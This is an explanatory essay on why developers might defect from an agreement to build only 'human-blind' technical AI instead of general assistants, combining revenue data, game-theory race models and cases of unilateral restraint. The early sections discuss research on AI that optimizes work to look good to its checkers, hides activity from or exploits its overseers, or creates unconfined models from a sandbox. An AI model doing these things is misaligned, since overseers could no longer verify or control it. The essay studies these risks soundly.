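# Defection incentives when developers agree to forgo general-purpose AI assistants

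## What developers would give up by building only technical AI

General-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are AI products that talk with people and help with almost any task. Some safety researchers have argued for a narrower kind of system called human-blind AI, which developers would build for technical work in fields such as mathematics or chemistry while letting it learn as little as possible about human minds and behaviour. They reason that a system with little knowledge of people would be bad at deceiving them.

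A developer that builds only technical AI leaves the market for assistants to its rivals, so it has good reason to want them to hold back too. In a restriction agreement, firms or states agree to build or sell only human-blind technical AI. A member defects if it serves the human-facing market while the others keep to the restriction. Each member could stand to gain by defecting, expect the others to defect, and leave early. Whether that happens depends on how much members would gain by leaving compared with what they would lose. No developers are known to have signed such an agreement, so the evidence on how one would fare comes from similar cases, such as AI firms that held back on their own.

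### Why some researchers are wary of AI that models people

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, set out the case for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They used "human models" to mean anything a system learns about what people value, approve of or do. They worried mainly about checking the system's work.

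Suppose an advanced AI system designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers test the system on data from invented cities and inspect its designs. If the system has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good to the engineers is fairly strong evidence of a good design. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may have partly optimized the design to look good. The engineers can't tell by inspection whether the design is good or only looks good, because inspection relies on human judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. The student's score rises, but it becomes a weaker measure of what the student knows.

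They conceded that leaving out human models only reduces the problem, though they thought the remaining pressure toward deception would be much milder than in a system that models its judges directly. Engineers who repeatedly debug a system and reject designs that look bad will still tend to select for versions that fool them.

Their other main argument was that a bug can do worse harm in an AI system with detailed knowledge of human preferences than in one that knows only about puzzles. In their toy example, a flipped sign turns a system that satisfies people's preferences into one that works against them. A good psychological model also helps a faulty system hide its activity or exploit its overseers' mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." More speculatively, they suggested that a detailed simulation of a person might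 itself be able to suffer, and that predicting goal-directed people might give rise to goal-directed parts within the system, though they thought the second effect small.

In a conversation published in 2021, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, told Garrabrant that human oversight needs models of humans. An overseer wants a system to explain its work in terms the overseer can follow, and to notice when it has misread a request. Both require the system to have some model of the overseer. Without one, people must specify each task completely in advance, and Kumar and Garrabrant themselves described such specifications as fragile because they usually leave out something people care about.

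This reply counts more against human-blind AI for some tasks than for others. A computer program can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to be persuaded that the proof is correct, but no program can check whether a transit network suits its riders. Human-blind AI is therefore most defensible where a mechanical test or laboratory measurement can show whether the output is right, which excludes a good deal of science and engineering.

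### Hubinger's STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a training plan that he called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer trains a model purely on abstract problems from those fields, then inspects its internal workings with transparency tools to make sure it isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox.

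Hubinger thought that the most capable systems of this kind would probably pursue goals at odds with people's, and he pointed out that a model confined to its sandbox might still create other models that were not confined. He hoped that both dangers would be easier to prevent in systems that do not model humans.

He also split the loose notion of a "competitive" proposal in two. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished product would fill the economic niches that people want advanced AI to fill. A human-blind model might be cheap to train but useless to a school that wants a tutor, which would make it training-competitive but not performance-competitive.

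Hubinger left open whether developers would lose anything in training, since that depended on how hard technical problems would be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. He was more worried about performance, writing that confinement to STEM problems could "massively limit the applicability" of an advanced system. He didn't list lost markets, and the only lost use he described in detail was research on aligning later AI systems with human wishes, which a model that never considers humans can't do. STEM AI might then speed up technology, including the technology for building more AI, without matching progress on making AI safe.

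But he thought protein folding and nanotechnology could bring economic benefits that easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI. That may be right, but he was counting benefits to everyone. A developer deciding whether to join a restriction agreement will look at how much it can charge for and when the money arrives. A new drug can take many years to reach patients, and much of its value goes to them and to the drug's maker, while an assistant earns subscription fees every month.

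### Which products a restriction would allow

A protein-structure model clearly counts as technical AI. It takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a shape, neither of which involves people. A theorem prover that works on formal statements also qualifies. Hubinger cited protein-structure prediction and theorem proving as STEM problems on which machine learning had already made progress.

Developers would have to give up tutors, because good teaching requires estimating what a pupil knows and has misunderstood. They would also give up companion chatbots, whose selling point is that they respond to one person's moods and history. A sales agent has to work out what will persuade a buyer, which comes close to the ability that worried Kumar and Garrabrant most. OpenAI introduced tools in November 2026 that let companies deploy agents to deal with prospective customers, according to PYMNTS's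 *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Coding agents are the hard case because their output is technical and tests can check much of it, but they take instructions in ordinary language, which are nearly always incomplete. Someone who asks for a login page expects an error message after a wrong password and will not think to say so. A useful agent guesses what the person meant. Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague request to a correct specification without modelling humans. They also observed that even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers. A working codebase surely carries more, since it is full of comments and names that programmers chose.

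A stripped-down coding agent that takes a formal specification and a set of tests, and returns code that satisfies them, might qualify as technical AI. But customers would then have to write the specification themselves, and avoiding that work is a large part of what they now pay for.

How a developer trains the system matters as much as what the system does. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one trained in a computer-generated environment. Commercial coding agents are built from general models trained on human data. Anthropic's applications, including Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Claude Science, all run on the Claude platform, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). An agreement that covered only what firms sell might permit Claude Science, while Claude Code might be arguable. Both would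 probably be prohibited if the agreement covered what firms build, and so would even a theorem prover whose developer had started from a general language model. Any law on the subject would need a definition of "technical" that settles which of these it covers.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's sales are better documented. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before offering shares to the public, is dated 26 October, and the company filed an amended version on 2 November. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026) gives the annual and half-year figures below, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the third-quarter figure. The run rate comes from Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped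 to an $81 Billion* (2026).

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. An anonymous source described its third-quarter results to Bloomberg, and The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's account as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The annualised figure is from BusinessToday's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). It replaces a $70 billion estimate that investors made by applying Anthropic's method of calculation to OpenAI.

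| Figure | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Interim accounts in the prospectus |
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Interim figure in the amended prospectus |
| Anthropic run rate, latest filing | $81 billion | Company's own projection |
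| OpenAI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI annualised revenue, September 2026 | about $50 billion | Press report |

US securities rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited interim ones, so Anthropic's 2025 revenue should be audited. It is probably the only audited figure in the table. Run rates stretch a short recent period over a whole year, so for a firm growing this fast they are far above the revenue it has actually taken in. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to 30 September was $35 billion, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

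OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, though they calculate revenue differently. OpenAI has about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, which PYMNTS put at 8.5% of weekly users, implying a total of about 1.2 billion weekly users. Anthropic mainly reaches businesses. More than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and they use Claude for tasks including coding, research and analysis.

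How much of this a restriction would remove depends heavily on coding, which neither company's published figures separate out. The latest coding-only number comes from an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Could Steal SpaceX’s IPO Crown*, who said Claude Code passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026. Xu Chao's *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元* reports figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put Anthropic's total run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and its increase in January at $3 billion. The total in February was therefore probably somewhat above $12 billion, and Claude Code would have made up about a fifth of it.

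The true share of coding is likely higher, because many customers reach Claude through its programming interface, pay by use, and may be writing software with it under another product's name. In 2025 Anthropic received about $3.8 billion from charges by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). But a customer paying by use might be running a coding agent or a sales agent, so coding's share can't be estimated from this split.

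Consumer revenue is a rough minimum for what developers would give up. SemiAnalysis estimated in mid-2026 that consumer subscriptions made up about 5% of Anthropic's run rate, and that consumers accounted for about 40% of OpenAI's. At the latest run rates, that is about $4 billion a year for Anthropic and $20 billion for OpenAI. An actual restriction would cost both firms more because it would also bar sales agents and other business products that deal with people. A ban on building any general models would eliminate nearly all their revenue. Anthropic draws "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, according to its prospectus, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It has no advertising or cloud business to fall back on.

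The two companies would therefore negotiate with different interests. Anthropic would probably lose a smaller share of its sales than OpenAI would under an agreement that allowed coding agents, but an agreement that banned them would remove the product behind much of Anthropic's growth.

Some of the loss would not appear in sales figures, because developers also use their assistants internally. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). Since April, the company's internal use, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than its monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay. A ban on building assistants, unlike a ban on selling them, would end this use, and the developer would lose a tool that rivals outside the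 agreement kept.

Anthropic has also made spending commitments on the assumption that its sales will continue. The Tech Portal put its purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The company would bring in $67.8 billion in a year at its third-quarter pace. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised $81.3 billion from its share offering in November, so it could pay its bills for a while after giving up a large part of its market, but it could not meet the full commitments that way.

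## When leaving the agreement pays

A restriction agreement could unravel even if every developer that signed it meant well. The argument that it would has five premises:

1. Serving people earns far more than technical work alone.
2. A firm that defects captures the business that the others forgo.
3. The others take so long to notice or punish the defection that it pays.
4. Suppliers outside the agreement sell assistants anyway, so restraint buys little safety.
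5. No available contract, law or payment changes any of this.

The revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic support the first premise. The second and third explain why a firm would want to be the one that leaves. The fourth gives a separate reason for leaving: even if no member had cheated, firms might drop a costly restriction that achieves nothing. The fifth rules out fixes such as fines or compensation. An example with invented numbers helps show how much depends on each premise.

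### Five firms and a market of 100

Suppose five firms have signed the agreement. Each earns 5 a year from technical work. The human-facing market is worth 100 a year, split equally among the firms that serve it. Each firm also values the safety that comes from full restraint at 30 a year, and this safety disappears as soon as anyone defects. The 30 includes only the value to the firm itself, which comes from lower legal risk, the wishes of its staff or its own chance of escaping a disaster. The public might gain far more, but that gain affects a firm's decision only as far as the firm cares about it.

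| Outcome | Technical work | Human-facing market | Safety | Total for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five hold back | 5 | 0 | 30 | 35 (C) |
| The firm defects alone | 5 | 100 | 0 | 105 (D) |
| The firm holds back while all the others defect | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All five defect | 5 | 20 | 0 | 25 (P) |

In any single year, a firm does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Defecting gets it 105 instead of 35 if the others all hold back, and 25 instead of 5 if they all defect. All five firms therefore defect and get 25 each, although they would have had 35 each if they had all kept the agreement. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

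But the firms meet again every year, so they can threaten to retaliate. Suppose the others take L years to discover a defection and respond, after which all five firms serve the market permanently. Whether this threat, called a grim trigger, deters defection depends on the discount factor d, the value a firm puts today on an income of 1 next year. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 values 100 next year at 90 today.

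A firm that stays in the agreement gets C every year, which is worth C/(1 − d) in total. A firm that leaves gets D for L years and P in every year after that, which is worth D(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) + P × d^L/(1 − d). Staying is at least as good when

d^L ≥ (D − C)/(D − P) = 70/80 = 0.875.

If the others respond after one year, the discount factor d must be at least 0.875 for a firm to stay in the agreement, which means it discounts the future by no more than about 14% a year. If they take two years, d must be at least 0.935, and the highest discount rate at which a firm would stay falls to about 7%. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would stay if the others respond after one year but leave if they take two.

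Doubt that the agreement will last has the same effect as impatience. Suppose a firm has a discount factor of 0.95 and sees a 10% chance each year that the agreement will collapse for some unrelated reason. With a one-year lag, the firm behaves as if its discount factor were 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which is too low for it to stay. Expecting the agreement to fail therefore makes failure more likely.

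A fine could remove the incentive to defect even for an impatient developer. If a lone defector had to pay 70 a year from the start, its payoff would fall from 105 to 35, the same as if it had stayed. But developers might not be legally able to write such a penalty into their own contract. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that an agreement between rivals to keep products off the market could break US antitrust law.

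### Temptation and mistrust

The result depends on how much the firms value safety. If they value it at 15 a year instead of 30, full restraint gives each firm 20, less than the 25 it gets when everyone defects. The firms then prefer an open market, so they would have no reason to sign the agreement, and the threat of returning to one would not deter anyone from defecting.

At 120 a year, full restraint gives each firm 125, more than the 105 it could get by being the only one to leave. But a firm that holds back while the others defect still gets only 5. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. It has two stable outcomes, everyone holding back and everyone defecting, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect each other to do.

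With these numbers, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma if they value safety at between 20 and 100 a year. Within that range, a higher value makes the agreement much easier to sustain. At 60, the condition becomes d^L ≥ 0.5, and a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would stay even if retaliation took six years.

The assurance game is also hard to solve. Suppose a firm that values safety at 120 thinks its four rivals will either all hold back or all defect. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that they all will is above 50%. If it instead thinks each rival decides independently, it has to be about 92% sure that each one will hold back. Even then, the chance that all four do is only about 70%, and if just one defects, joining it in the market is worth 50.

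Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described the AI companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. That risk is present in both games. They differ in what a firm would do if it were certain that all its rivals were holding back.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, takes up that question for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, losing control of the resulting AI is worth −9, and nobody building it is worth 0. A lone builder with a 5% chance of losing control can expect 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so it builds. At 20% it can expect 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it prefers not to build if the other side also holds back. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt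 at 10%. If losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the change happens at 1%.

One commenter replied that winning could be as good as disaster would be bad, for example to a leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing. The crossover would then be at 50% or higher. Grace (2026), however, argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

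These arguments are stronger for a pause on superintelligence than for a restriction agreement. A firm that breaks a restriction by selling a tutor or a sales agent runs little immediate risk of destroying itself, and it earns revenue at once. Unless developers come to see ordinary assistants as dangerous to them, they will probably value restraint much less than the market they give up. A restriction agreement would then be a prisoner's dilemma, or firms would not want to restrict themselves at all.

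Developers' public statements don't show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) took this as a sign that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did, which would be an assurance game. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to hold back, and it could make the same offer without meaning to keep its side. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In 2023 an open letter asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead put this down to their having no confidence that the others would follow, but labs in either game could have kept training.

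### Races with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of an AI race, allows no retaliation. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is one minus its safety level. The model also includes enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

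A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so the added risk of disaster matters less to its choice. When no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each team in equilibrium chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving e, the enmity between teams, makes the two-team race completely safe but only lowers the risk with five teams to 60%.

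Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or both capabilities are public. A leader who can see a rival close behind has reason to cut precautions. The earlier finding that fast detection helps still holds, because firms need to know whether their rivals are complying, not how capable they are. An inspector who reported violations but kept technical progress confidential could avoid some of the danger.

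Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed and the risk of disaster rises. The paper also finds that above a critical market size, firms race toward AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. As in the five-firm example, competition can leave every firm worse off.

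Judging by both models, restraint would probably be easier with fewer developers. Neither model covers an agreement to leave a market, because the firms in them are all trying to build the same thing and differ only in how carefully they do it.

### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that would make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to a number in the five-firm example. The first is trust, meaning the probability that the others will cooperate. The second is a high shared gain from cooperation (the 35). The other three are a limited loss for a firm that cooperates alone (raising the 5), a limited gain from cheating (lowering the 105) and a high shared loss when everyone cheats (lowering the 25).

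In a single year, trust doesn't remove the incentive to leave in the example, since a firm that is certain its rivals will stay still gets 105 by leaving. Askell and her co-authors thought that one-shot games made the problem look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate. They also asked why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, and thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and customers already make selling unsafe drugs expensive. This counts against the fifth premise, but drug regulators punish companies for harmful products, whereas a restriction would have to punish developers for selling products that customers like.

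They acknowledged that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage from moving first, and that in many industries later entrants do better. If that is also true in AI, a firm that kept to the agreement for two years could return to the market without much permanent damage. They also noted that real agreements may not clearly separate cooperating from cheating. This would be a serious problem for a restriction agreement, because coding agents are hard to classify. Under a grim trigger, one false accusation would end the agreement. Forgiving a first offence would avoid that but give a real defector more time in the market.

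### How delay weakens restraint

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) have since modelled the detection lag directly in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research.

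When the risk is low, racing pays both firms more than pacing, so no agreement to pace can last. When the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable. In one illustration, a leader that slows down against a rival who keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. When the risk is high, pacing remains stable but endless racing doesn't, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by slowing down for a while. In the five-firm example, by contrast, a firm that holds back alone always loses money.

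If rivals can see each other's progress immediately, and racing is still the better response to a rival that races, the threat of permanent racing sustains pacing whenever both firms do at least as well when both pace as when both race. Likewise, in the five-firm example, d^L is 1 when L is zero, so restraint holds as long as C is at least P, however impatient the firms are.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress for a fixed period. At intermediate risk, pacing survives only if that period is no longer than a critical lag, because a firm that races in secret builds a lead it keeps after the rival responds. Their formula gives a critical lag about seven times as long at a hazard rate of 0.9 as at 0.6, using the profit and discount rates from their illustration and a constant hazard above the safety line. At high enough risk, pacing can survive any lag. They suggested that outside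 evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the period of secrecy.

How long a defection goes undetected would depend on what the agreement forbids. A developer couldn't sell a mass-market assistant for two years without its rivals noticing, but it might be able to train one in private, which inspectors could find much harder to detect.

*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop only once and learn of a rival's decision to stop after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind until the rival notices, and the rival's continued work keeps both exposed to disaster. If detection is too slow, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm also keeps racing if it thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. When firms trust each other more, early stopping becomes possible, but faster detection can then do harm before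 it helps, because a firm that expects to detect a stop quickly is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired human participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their unsafe choices reflected early momentum, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and their own attitude to risk, not just expected profit. In the similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which lasts nine rounds on average, unsafe development always earns more within a round but adds to the chance that the company loses everything at the end. Companies in that game bear the risk of their own unsafe choices, whereas a firm that breaks a restriction has less reason to stop because it also destroys the safety its rivals were giving up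 revenue for.

### Unequal firms, lasting leads and outside suppliers

The five firms in the example are identical, which makes agreement look easier than it would be. Suppose one of them would win 60 of the 100 in an open market, and the other four would get 10 each. The large firm gets 65 when everyone defects, so it has no reason to accept the 35 it would get under the agreement. The small firms get only 15 when everyone defects, so they would want the agreement more than identical firms would, but they can't preserve the safety benefit without the large one. Real developers also differ in this way, since OpenAI depends far more on consumers than Anthropic does.

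The example also assumes that a defector goes back to an equal share once the others retaliate. If its head start lets it keep more than 30 of the 100, it gets more than 35 a year even after retaliation, and leaving is more profitable however patient it is. A data flywheel could give it such a lead.

Some people expect a much more decisive lead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called arms control around superintelligence extremely unstable because breaking out would be too easy. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argued that states can build nuclear weapons without firing them, while building AGI and "firing" it are the same action. If they are right, a rival that discovers the defection afterwards has no way to retaliate, and the repeated game becomes a single round. But the market for assistants hasn't worked like that so far. OpenAI and Anthropic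 sell overlapping products and neither has driven the other out, so a firm that defected with an ordinary assistant would probably face serious competition once the others returned.

Another simplification, that a single defection destroys the whole safety benefit, makes restraint look too easy. If half of the benefit survived, the defector would share in it and receive a payoff of 120. With a one-year lag, a firm would then need a discount factor of about 0.89 to stay in the agreement, up from 0.875.

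Outside suppliers can do damage out of proportion to their sales. Suppose they hold 10 of the market's 100 whatever the five firms do, and their assistants cut the safety value of the agreement from 30 to 15. Full restraint is then worth 20 to each firm, while general defection gives each of them 5 plus a fifth of 90, or 23, so the firms would rather abandon the agreement. If the outsiders instead took half the market and halved the safety benefit, the required discount factor would stay at 0.875, because the gain from defecting would shrink along with the benefit. The fourth premise is therefore strongest when a few outside products cause most of the danger.

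Finally, the market in the example stays the same size. With safety worth 30, no firm would gain by leaving if the market were below 30. Between 30 and 150, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma, and above 150 they would prefer everyone leaving to everyone staying. If the real market keeps growing as fast as Anthropic's sales did in 2026, an agreement that suited every member at signing could become unattractive to all of them within a few years, even if they still valued safety just as much.

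## What happened to AI developers that held back alone

In the five-firm example, a firm that holds back alone would earn more by joining its rivals, so its restraint shouldn't last. Real developers have still held back alone. Some delayed a product, some turned away a kind of customer, and Anthropic promised to stop training if its models became too dangerous. None of them gave up anything as large as the market for assistants, so these cases are an easy test of restraint. A developer that couldn't keep a limit that cost it little revenue would be unlikely to keep one that took away most of its revenue, but keeping the smaller limit is much weaker evidence that it would keep the larger one.

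### Chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

Google had a working chatbot, Meena, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its researchers described Meena in January 2020, and the company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in 2021. Google released neither chatbot to the public, apart from a limited test of LaMDA in 2022. Its executives told staff that a chatbot that made things up would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. They may also have worried about search advertising, since people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on an advert.

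OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later. Competition ended Google's restraint. Chatbots still made things up in March 2023, but Google now had much more to lose by waiting.

Google did not lose the market for good. In October 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 650 million monthly users for Gemini, Bard's successor. This fits Askell et al.'s point about late entrants, although Google could promote its chatbot through its own search engine and phone software, which few other developers could do.

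Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It began selling Claude in March 2023, saying that Claude was no longer as far ahead of the AI the public could already use. By waiting about a year, Anthropic may have missed the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, though nobody knows whether Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did.

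By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's launch had removed much of the reason for waiting, since the race that Claude might have started had already begun. This supports the fourth premise (restraint achieves little when others sell the product anyway) more than the second (a defector captures the business). But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to sell then, because it was a start-up that needed money for its next model.

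### Refusing police and military customers

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon banned police from using its Rekognition service for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had a national law governing it.

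Police forces could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia. In 2023, Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that US police had run nearly a million searches with its software. Displacement, the share of forgone business that moves to suppliers outside a restriction, was therefore probably high.

The limits lasted much longer than Google's reluctance over chatbots. Microsoft tightened its rules in 2024, barring US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. IBM's position became less clear in 2023, when it took a contract of about £55 million to build the British government a biometrics platform that included face matching. IBM said this did not conflict with its promise. All three companies could keep their limits because police face recognition was almost certainly a tiny part of their sales.

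Google's promise not to build AI for weapons also began with a protest. In 2018 thousands of its employees objected to Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google published the promise that June and let the contract lapse the following year. It dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Palantir reportedly took over Google's part of Maven. Microsoft won the cloud contract, which the Pentagon later cancelled.

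Google dropped the promise in February 2025, after more than six years. Google's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Competition was part of the reason, but lost revenue was probably a small part. Even the full $200 million was less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. Google's leaders were at least as concerned with competition between countries, and the political mood had changed since 2018.

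Anthropic also clashed with the Pentagon over military-use agreements in early 2026, as Moran recalled in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI soon signed its own agreement and took the business. Anthropic could afford the loss, since its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

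### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. It promised to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level of capability without them. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI.

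Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to install safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

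The promise had lasted almost two and a half years without requiring the kind of pause Anthropic feared, so no rival had taken business from it during one. The company dropped the promise because it expected keeping it to be costly and do little good. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

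Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put less weight on competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he was mainly correcting design flaws and had pushed for the change for about a year. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its models from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do this within two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also thought the policy distorted Anthropic's assessments, because staff knew that declaring a model dangerous could have enormous consequences.

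Some of these flaws would have existed even without rivals. Anthropic would have found it just as hard to keep out a hostile state, and might still have struggled to tell whether a model was dangerous. But Karnofsky thought slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same, which he considered implausible. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic weakened the promise instead of accepting a long pause.

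The promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund pointed to an escape clause in a footnote. At first it let Anthropic loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, but a later version let the company do so if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards before fully defining the fourth, despite a 2023 promise to define it first. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that requirement.

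Some people outside the company had taken the promise as binding. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him it was more than a dozen times. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen few specific examples.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and some conditional promises. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build one, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. It would also delay if all its competitors at that level had strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them. A firm in an assurance game would make much the same offer. But Anthropic itself would judge whether its rivals' measures were strong enough, and it could find reasons to doubt them when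 a delay became expensive.

Williams and Freund thought it better to admit these limits than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. If that happened, every other developer would find it harder to justify holding back.

### The pauses of 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some training within months of that change. Slowing down already had support inside the companies. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

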